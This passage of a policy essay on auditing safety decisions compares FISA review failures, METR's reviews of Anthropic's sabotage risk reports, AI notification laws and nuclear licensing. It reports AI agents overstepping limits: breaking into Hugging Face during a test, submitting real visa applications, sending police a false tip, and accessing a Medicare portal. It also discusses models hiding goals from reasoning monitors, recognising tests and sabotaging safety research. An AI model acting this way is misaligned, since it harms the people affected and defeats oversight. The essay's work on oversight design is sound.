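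*Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) covers 29 applications from eight FBI offices, which his team reviewed to find out whether the Page case was exceptional. The FBI could not find the Woods files for four of them, and in three of those cases did not know whether a file had ever existed. In each of the other 25 applications, the team found statements that the file contradicted or did not support. These applications had an average of about 20 problems each, and one had about 65. Agents who prepared renewals told the team that they checked only the new statements because they had verified the old ones the first time, although FBI policy required them to check both.

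The government already had evidence of this. Over the same period, its own reviewers had examined 42 applications from these offices and reported about 390 problems in 39 of them. They had given each office advance notice of which application they would check, so agents had time to gather missing documents. FBI headquarters never analysed the results as a whole. The review reports classed none of the problems as material, but the FBI had not asked the Justice Department lawyers responsible for judging materiality to assess them.

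Horowitz's team chose the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so the sample does not give an exact error rate for all FBI applications. A gap in a file also does not necessarily mean that the application contained a false statement. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later recorded that the department had reported to the court 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. Both figures are far lower than the roughly 500 problems in the files. But the department was judging its own mistakes, and Horowitz's team had not looked for omissions, which did the most harm in the Page case.

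### What the court changed

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court responded by making the duty of candour more specific. Any lawyer who submits an application must now declare that, to the best of their knowledge, it fairly reflects all information that might reasonably call it into question. The FBI's revised request form included a reminder to agents to report facts that undermined probable cause, but the court could not see how the new questions would draw out those facts and ordered the government to check whether they did.

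An outside adviser contributed to this scepticism. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), chiefly in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. It asked one of them, David Kris, to assess the government's reform plans. He found them on the right track but insufficient, and the government added to them in response. Such an adviser would have been less useful on the original Page applications, whose errors were factual, unless the adviser could also have seen the FBI's files.

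Congress went further in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* of 2024. The presiding judge must designate a lawyer to analyse applications to monitor an American, including the strength of the evidence and any material weaknesses. This is close to a challenger's job, although a lawyer who sees only the application cannot know what the FBI left out. The Act also generally requires the court to have an outside adviser in its yearly review of Section 702, a programme that collects foreigners' communications through American companies.

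KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reported that the legal authority for that programme lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection has continued under an approval that the court gave in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the programme's renewal as unsettled on 18 November. If Congress does not restore the programme, the court will have no more yearly approvals to seek advice on.

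### What a high approval rate proves

Critics often call the surveillance court a rubber stamp because it approves nearly every application. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they are right, because it depends on which applications the government decides to submit.

In an invented example, investigators propose 100 applications, 20 of which are too weak to deserve approval. If government lawyers drop 19 of the weak ones, a judge who approves everything will grant the remaining 81, including one weak application. If the lawyers drop none, the same judge will grant all 100, including 20 weak ones. The approval rate is 100% either way. A careful judge who receives the 81 filtered applications and rejects only the weak one will approve about 99%, almost the same rate as the judge who approves everything.

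The Page case is some evidence of such filtering. When the FBI first considered monitoring him, in August 2016, its lawyers thought the evidence for probable cause was a "close call", and the government did not apply. It went ahead in September after receiving Steele's reports. The lawyers let that misleading application through because they were missing the same facts the court was.

A high approval rate therefore proves neither that a reviewer is careless nor that the approved applications were sound, since the court had approved all 29 applications that Horowitz sampled. The same applies to a safety committee that has never blocked an AI model. To judge such a committee, an auditor would want to know which proposals the developer withdrew, delayed or changed before the vote, and what an independent check of the approved proposals found.

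### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed public record of an outside review of an AI developer's safety argument comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in October 2025. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for Anthropic's models at the time. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the report internally.

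The argument rests on three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic shared the full unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. It then asked for more detail on five subjects.

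One of those questions exposed a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's staff and monitoring systems read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic first answered that its training had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

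METR could not have learned this from public documents or by testing the model. Anthropic had given a confident answer without checking thoroughly, and a request for details was enough to make it check. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding anything.

METR disagreed mainly with the second claim. Even if Opus 4 cannot conceal a complicated plan, it may still be able to conceal a bad goal, because training could make concealment a habit that the model never needs to reason about in writing. The model might learn to recognise tests in the same way, which would make its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence for the third claim. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models. Without precautions, even current systems might be able to do so.

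METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, largely because of experience with earlier models and the model's limited abilities. Its conclusion depended heavily on the claim that the model's abilities were limited, which will get weaker as models improve.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The difference isn't an exact measure of how much Anthropic fixed, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic resolved some earlier ones by explaining itself to METR without changing the report. Still, METR left a much better record than QinetiQ did on the Nimrod. A reader can see what METR asked, where it disagreed and how much each disagreement mattered to the conclusion.

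The review also had serious limits. To check the company's answers to the checklist, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. In a comment on the review, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many claims and that its current practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the process. METR was an auditor, free to agree with Anthropic, and nobody outside the company had the job of making the strongest case that Opus 4 was dangerous.

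In 2026 METR made it easier to see how its criticism affected the developer. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May METR again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR recommended the original to readers because it assessed the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. Publishing both reviews lets readers tell how good the developer's argument was before an outsider helped improve it.

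Developers' control over publication has also loosened a little. Anthropic had the right to check the 2025 review for confidential information before METR released it, and asked for no changes. METR later ran a pilot study of several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which the participants had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

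### Sign-off inside OpenAI

OpenAI makes its decisions through internal bodies. Under its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of staff assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide whether to follow it, and a board committee oversees the process. The training guidelines of September 2026 add the dissent report and the three vetoes described earlier.

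The dissent report is a better safeguard than a Woods file in that it gives someone a reason to ask what the training team left out. But it is still an internal check, like the Woods Procedures, in which an FBI supervisor signed each form. Its author may also depend on the training team for the facts, as the Justice Department's lawyers depended on FBI agents.

In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the company's fixes. The break-in at Hugging Face came before the new guidelines, so it does not show whether they work. A fairer test would be how often a dissent report has changed, delayed or stopped a training run, and whether the objections OpenAI overruled proved correct later.

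### Signs of a failing review

Most of these failures left traces that an auditor or panel could have noticed before the decision.

| Failure mode | Example | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The authors assume that the system is safe | Nimrod | They cite a good record without allowing for age or modifications, and cannot name a finding that would have changed their conclusion |
| Reviewers approve unfinished work | Nimrod | Hazards are still "open" at sign-off, or "further work" has no owner or date |
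| The independent adviser does not engage | QinetiQ on the Nimrod | The adviser has no written questions or objections to show |
| The applicant leaves out unfavourable facts | Page applications | Every statement has a source, but nobody has listed the evidence against the conclusion |
| The people making the declaration lack the facts | Justice Department lawyers | They have not seen the underlying files, or they accept "outside scope" as an answer |
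| Old claims go unchecked | FBI renewals | Wording carries over from one version to the next with no record of a new check |
| Advance notice flatters the results | The government's own accuracy reviews | Documents in the file date from after the notice, or surprise checks find more faults |
| The organisation grades its own errors | The government's own accuracy reviews | Reviewers report hundreds of errors and class none as material |
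| A confident answer has little behind it | Anthropic on training pressure | The answer does not state who checked or how, and it changes when someone asks for details |
| The reviewer has to rely on good faith | METR's 2025 review | Key figures come only from the developer, and the reviewer has interviewed few employees |
| A high approval rate passes for quality | Surveillance court | There is no count of withdrawn or altered proposals, and nobody independent has rechecked the approved ones |
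| Dissent stays inside the company | OpenAI's training guidelines | Outsiders cannot find out how many objections staff raised or what happened to them |

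## Notifying the regulator

An audit begins with notice to the regulator, so someone outside the company is involved before the outcome is decided. AI laws already require developers to report a good deal to governments, but almost all of it concerns past events.

### Why a report after the decision comes too late

Suppose M's developer starts using M internally on 2 June and releases it to the public on 1 September (both dates are invented). California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. If the developer sends one summary on 1 June and the next on 1 September, the state first reads about M's internal use 91 days after it began, on the day of the public release. The developer must also publish a report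 on each new model, but can wait until release day. It can therefore meet every deadline without giving any official a chance to question M's safety case before release.

The state could still object on 2 September, but its position would be much weaker. If the developer has let people download M, nobody can recall the copies. If the developer runs M on its own computers, it can withdraw M, but by then customers have built products on M and managers have staked their reputations on it.

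The burden of proof has also moved from the developer to the government. Before release, M stays inside the company unless the developer can make its case. After release, the government normally has to show why M should come down. Suppose a panel approves a model only if it is at least 80% confident that the model is safe, and a regulator withdraws a model only if it is at least 80% confident that the model is unsafe. If their confidence in M's safety is between 20% and 80%, M stays off the market if it is reviewed before release, but stays on the market if it has already been released.

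### What should trigger a notice

The start of a training run is the earliest useful trigger. The developer can still change the training method, containment or monitoring at that point, but there is no finished model to test, so the safety case has to rely on earlier models and forecasts. Article 52 of the EU AI Act comes closest to this trigger. It requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The threshold is usually 10^25 computing operations in training. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training ends. However, the notification doesn't have to say whether anyone is about to decide if the model is safe.

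Internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer has it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. A rule triggered only by release would not have covered them. Interest in using internal use as a trigger is growing. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government a closer look at how AI is used to develop new models.

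Release is the easiest trigger for notification to define, and it covers the decision that exposes the most people to risk. But it is also the latest trigger, and by then the developer has spent most of the model's budget and is least willing to accept that it should start again.

Developers should also have to notify the regulator of material changes to a model, but the threshold is hard to set. If it is too low, the regulator will get a notice for every weekly update and stop reading them, and if it is too high, a developer can get a modest version of a model approved and then add the dangerous parts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to create federal oversight of frontier AI, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples are releasing the model's weights (the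 numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy), allowing customers to retrain the model, and adding a feature. This definition fits further training by the developer less well, even though such training can change what the model can do without changing how people access it. It would be better to base the threshold on the safety case, so that the developer must give notice of any change that takes the model outside the scope of the case or casts doubt on one of its claims.

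A developer can report an incident only after it happens, but can still do so before deciding whether to resume operation. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that these practices call for developers to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before the affected systems resume operation. If the developer also tells the regulator when it proposes to resume, the incident report serves as advance notice of the restart.

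The same guidance covers near-misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. It defines an incident partly by whether an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. A regulator told only about harm would not be told about this case, even though it is direct evidence about whether a test environment keeps a model contained.

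### How far ahead, and with what powers

The notice period has to allow at least enough time for the regulator to appoint a challenger and get them access to the evidence, and for the review itself. American proposals tend to use 30 days. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The notice period should begin when the regulator confirms that the notice is complete, so that a developer cannot start it by submitting an incomplete form.

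The regulator's powers can range from very light to very strong:

- **Read.** Officials receive the notice and file it. This leaves a record, but it changes nothing unless someone can act on what they read.
- **Attend.** An official observes the hearing, which makes it harder for the panel to ignore an objection.
- **Question.** Officials can put questions to the developer and require written answers before the decision.
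- **Appoint a challenger.** If nobody independent is arguing against the case, the regulator chooses someone who will.
- **Halt.** The regulator can postpone the decision or forbid the training, use or release.

The powers to question the developer and to appoint a challenger seem to offer the most benefit for the burden they impose. METR had no power to stop anything, yet its request for details was enough to make Anthropic correct its account of training pressure. A power to halt gives a developer a stronger reason to answer, but it brings the government into every close decision and needs rules of evidence, time limits and appeals. Without that power, a regulator can still use the other two to improve the record on which the panel rules.

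### What current laws require

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act requires a filing unusually early, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). But the statement registers the company rather than announcing a particular decision, so a developer can file it once and train or release several models before the next renewal, normally due after two years.

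Illinois goes furthest on audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York has such a rule. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028. The audit is a compliance check, so the auditor need not judge whether a safety case is sound.

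The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details the AI Act's duties for developers that sign it. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, containing the risk assessment and the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable. This report is the closest document to a safety case that existing rules require. The developer must submit it by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some circumstances, so the AI Office has no guaranteed time to read it before release.

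The table sets out the main duties to inform an authority. The last five rows are bills, not law.

| Text | Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority with jurisdiction |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments | Internal use | Every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
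| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Before the activity; renewal every two years or after certain changes | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The same office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
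| Illinois SB 315 | Audit results | Annual compliance audit, from 2028 | After the audit | The public, through required publication |
| EU AI Act | Notification of a model | Systemic-risk threshold reached or expected | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Model report | Putting the model on the EU market | By that date, with limited grace | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Incident report | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
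| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incident report | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce; for the 24-hour report, law enforcement |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Summary of risk assessments | Internal use | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Under Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compliance audit report | Annual audit | 30 days after the developer receives it | Under Secretary and Attorney General |
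| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verifier's report | Continuing assessment | At least every six months | Under Secretary and developer, simultaneously |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Access to the model, its tests and deployment plans | First release or substantial modification | Before deployment, with 30 days for review and a possible 30 more | National Security Agency |

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would both have governments learn what an audit found, but neither generally requires that the regulator hear of an audit before the auditor reaches a conclusion. The exception in the federal bill is an extra assessment ordered by the Under Secretary, which the government would already know about. The European texts provide for early notice of a model and a report by release, but not for notice of a hearing. None of the enacted laws in the table requires a two-sided hearing on a safety case.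 California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern who may verify or audit AI systems, not when a regulator finds out about an audit.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) combines outside assessment with a power to stop a developer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as a company grows. The heaviest duties apply to a "very large" developer, defined as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

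Such a developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants must show independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods. The IVO assesses whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Assessing this is better than checking whether the developer followed its own rules.

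The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether it is adequate. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

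These reports are due on fixed dates, regardless of when the developer makes its decisions. If the verifier reports on 1 March and the developer releases M on 2 March, the next regular report may not arrive until September. The verifier may have examined M earlier, because it has continuing access, but the bill does not require the developer to wait for its opinion before releasing M. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight "begins too late" without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Advance notice would also help with the records, because the developer would have to write down its reasons and open problems before it knew how the release would turn out.

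The bill requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk from a model to refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release through an emergency order, the bill's strongest tool. The first order is provisional, and the Secretary issues it after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too urgent for that.

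The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government must hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is, for example, arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the challenge.

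This hearing has two opposing sides, and both see the evidence. But it begins only after the government has decided to act, and the burden of proof falls on the government rather than, as in a safety case, on the developer. The Secretary may also appoint the officer who presides over the hearing about the Secretary's own order. A developer could reasonably object to that, just as outsiders object to a safety review run by the developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these orders as the only way federal officials may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from improvised bans but leaves federal officials no milder power to postpone a release while someone checks a doubtful safety case.

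### Proposals after the November elections

The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends in January must start again.

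The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes much closer to real advance notice. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. Officials therefore couldn't block a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency could approve a dangerous one by default. The review would cover cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, so an argument about sabotage by the model itself might receive little attention. A single agency would conduct the review, with nobody assigned to argue against release.

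The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so these limits might exclude the event the bill's sponsors were responding to.

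### Two cases of late notice

The Medicare portal case in Australia shows how late notification can hold up a response. The portal, which belongs to the country's public health insurance system, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after it happened. For 10 to 40 of those days, OpenAI had information that the people responsible for the portal lacked, so they could not use it to look for the weakness, preserve their own records or decide whether to warn anyone.

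A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have brought the notice forward to 3 September at the latest. California's 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because a message on 10 September would have been on time if OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August. It is also unclear whether the event would count as a critical safety incident under each of these laws. Under the American rules in the table, even a prompt report would have gone to an American authority, so a sensible notice rule would also require the developer to tell whoever runs the affected system.

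A second case shows why a deadline counted from discovery is not enough. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so even a duty to report immediately would have saved only days. The remedy there is better monitoring, which a regulator can encourage by asking for three dates in every report: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told those affected. A developer with long gaps between the first two dates should not be able to rely on "no known incidents" as strong evidence in a safety case.

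### What nuclear licensing adds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a developed system for telling outsiders about pending safety decisions. A company that wants to build or run a reactor submits an application with a detailed safety analysis. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. The NRC then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, inviting requests for a hearing. People whose interests the licence may affect generally have 60 days to ask to intervene.

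An intervener must put forward at least one "contention", a specific dispute with the application that is supported by facts or expert opinion and could affect the outcome. General opposition to nuclear power is not enough. In safety-case terms, a contention is a defeater with some evidence behind it. The rule filters out vague objections, but it also makes intervention expensive, because the objector needs expertise before the hearing begins.

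If the NRC admits a contention, it holds a contested hearing, usually before a board that includes a lawyer and technical experts. The intervener can present evidence against the application, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. If nobody intervenes, the Atomic Energy Act still requires a hearing before the NRC grants a construction permit for a commercial reactor. By the time of this uncontested hearing, the NRC's staff have usually finished their review and support the application, so they and the applicant both want it approved. The commissioners examine whether the staff's review was adequate but do not repeat it. They can catch gaps, but nobody at the hearing is assigned to look for reasons to refuse the permit.

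Recent reforms aim to speed up nuclear licensing. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make licensing more efficient, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has begun to conduct some uncontested hearings in writing. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months, streamline its public hearings, and issue final rules by November 2026. Holding an uncontested hearing in writing probably does little harm, since no one is opposing the application. Giving outsiders less time to prepare a contention, or formal objection, would do more harm, because that is the stage at which new objections are raised.

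An AI regulator could copy the completeness check, the notice, the fixed window and the requirement that objections be specific, but it could not rely on volunteers as much. Much of a reactor application is public, so an outside engineer can study it and find a fault. Most of the evidence behind M's safety case is secret, and outsiders cannot raise specific objections to tests they don't know about. An open invitation to intervene would therefore leave many hearings uncontested. An appointed challenger with access to the evidence solves this problem, and members of the public can still send that challenger what they know.

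### Secrets, delay and capture

The most common worry about early notice is that it will leak secrets, such as a release date that competitors and investors could use or a list of a model's weaknesses that attackers could use. A notice can identify an unresolved weakness without explaining how to exploit it, and the detailed evidence can stay where the auditor and challenger inspect it. The law can also keep reports confidential. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts certain reports from the state's public records law, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for verifiers' reports at federal level. A regulator can receive the full notice in confidence and publish a shorter version on the day of the decision.

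Even if a notice is kept from the public, a frank list of open defeaters could be used against the developer in court. Hoefer warns that a candid incident report may be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, because it records what a company knew and when, and the same applies to such a list. Lawyers may respond by making the list short and vague. Legal protection for honest entries would reduce that temptation, but if it were too broad, a developer could disclose a danger, release the model anyway and escape the consequences. A narrow rule would work better, giving a developer credit for listing a problem promptly but no protection for what it does about the problem afterwards.

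Delay is a real drawback of a notice period, but the delay can be shorter than the period itself. If M's developer fixes its release date eight weeks ahead, a 30-day notice can run alongside the final testing and add no delay. If the developer decides only ten days ahead, the rule delays the release by 20 days. The rule would therefore cause the longest delays where plans change quickly, as they often do in AI. A developer must also be free to fix a security hole or tighten a safeguard immediately and tell the regulator afterwards, because waiting out the notice period would leave a known danger in place.

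Capture is harder to deal with. A regulator that meets the same few companies before every decision may come to share their assumptions and depend on their staff for expertise. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-written by Bogen, that warns about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals. Early notice can make capture worse if officials help the developer polish its case in private and later have to judge it. They would then be in the same position as the Nimrod project team, which signed off work it was responsible for getting done.

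Sending the notice to more than one authority reduces the risk of capture. The Illinois law, once in force, will require developers to send incident reports to both an emergency agency and the Attorney General, and the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general ask for copies of many reports. Officials should also put their questions in writing and give them to the challenger, who can then see whether the regulator dropped a point after a private meeting. To address the moat objection, thresholds should be based on risk, and a small developer that crosses them should get public help. Capture would still be possible, but a regulator that learns of decisions only afterwards also depends on the developer, since it hears the developer's account of a choice that nobody can reverse.

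### A model notice

The outline below is a design proposal that combines parts of the laws and procedures above. The example concerns the public release of M, and its details are invented.

| Part of the notice | What the developer states | Example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The exact model version, what the panel will decide and the earliest date of the decision | Release of M, version 3, to anyone with a free account; no decision before 1 September |
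| Claim and scope | The top claim, the conditions under which it holds and when it expires | M stays below a one in ten million chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths; valid for one year or until M receives further training |
| Point of no return | Which steps the developer can reverse and which it cannot | The developer can withdraw online access; it will not release M's weights |
| Tests | The number and purpose of all tests run, planned or abandoned, including failures | 50 attacks on a simulated control system, none successful; one abandoned test with better tools |
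| Open problems | Each known defeater, who is dealing with it and by when | M may have recognised the simulation; the test team will report by 20 July |
| Incidents | Incidents and near-misses since the last notice, with the dates they happened and the dates the developer discovered them | One near-miss on 4 May, discovered on 9 May |
| People | The auditor, challenger and panel, with who chose and pays them | Auditor appointed; no challenger yet, so the developer asks the regulator to name one |
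| Timetable | The dates for disclosure, written objections, the hearing and the decision | Notice complete on 1 July; objections by 5 August; hearing on 20 August |
| Regulator's options | What the regulator may do and by when it must reply | Attend, send questions or appoint a challenger by 15 July; request a postponement at any time before the decision |
| Confidential material | What the developer has left out of the public version and why | Details of the attack methods, because they could help an attacker |
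| Changes | A promise to report anything that affects the safety case, and a rule for restarting the clock | Report within 72 hours; if the change affects the top claim, the panel sets a new hearing date |
| Attestation | A named executive's statement that the notice is accurate and leaves out nothing that would count against the case | Signed by the head of safety, with a list of the teams that supplied the facts |

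## Choosing the panel and the challenger

The example notice names an auditor for M but no challenger, so the regulator has to find one. Someone must also choose the panel and decide who pays everyone. A developer that controls these choices can hold a two-sided hearing and still face little real opposition.

### Critics with orders to find flaws

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expect people who write a safety case for their own system to reason towards the answer they want. Their "dialectical method" allows for this by having the developer's team argue as strongly as it can that the system is safe, while challengers explicitly aim to find gaps and weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a criminal trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side.

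For a safety case about cyberattacks, the developer should first recruit a team that includes at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI. The team then searches its own argument for defeaters, using checklists, AI tools and "pre-mortems", in which members imagine that the safety case has failed and work out the most likely reason. Next, experts from elsewhere in the company look for defeaters that the team missed. Finally, outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same. The developer revises the case after each round and records any doubt it can't resolve.

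Each round would probably catch different problems in M's case. The team might notice that 50 attacks on the simulated control system are too few. A colleague from another department might know that real power stations run older software than the simulation did. An outsider might ask why M would attack the control system at all when it could trick an employee into giving it a password. The last objection is the hardest for the team to think of, because it concerns a route that nobody tested.

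The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch a missile inadvertently. A participant credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Barrett and colleagues also argue that the two sides' biases largely cancel out, but this depends on the biases being about equally strong. Suppose the developer puts M's risk at a tenth of its true level and the challenger puts it at ten times the true level. If the panel takes the geometric mean, it gets the right answer. But if the challenger is more scrupulous and only doubles the true risk, the panel's estimate is less than half of what it should be. A panel that averages the estimates therefore rewards whichever side exaggerates more. The panel needs to decide which objections the developer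 has answered, and to treat each side's overall estimate as little more than a statement of its position.

The method also has no separate judge. It improves the safety case, but the developer still decides when the case is good enough and can answer an objection by rewording a claim without making the system safer. An audit needs to keep the version the challenger first attacked so that the panel can see what changed.

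### Four places to put the critic

| Arrangement | Closest existing example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own red team | OpenAI's dissent reports | Knows the system well and can work on it early | Its members work for the company that wants approval |
| An auditor who is both critic and judge | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, which do not bind Anthropic | Only one outside team needs access | The auditor rules on its own objections |
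| A separate paid challenger | None in AI; opposing lawyers and experts in court | Someone is responsible for the case against the system | May go easy on whoever does the hiring |
| A public advocate | State offices that argue for customers when utilities seek higher prices | Does not need the developer's goodwill | Must compete with AI companies for scarce experts |

A developer should have an internal red team whatever else it does, because staff can find a flaw months before an outsider sees the system. But the panel may never learn what the team objected to, as with OpenAI's dissent reports.

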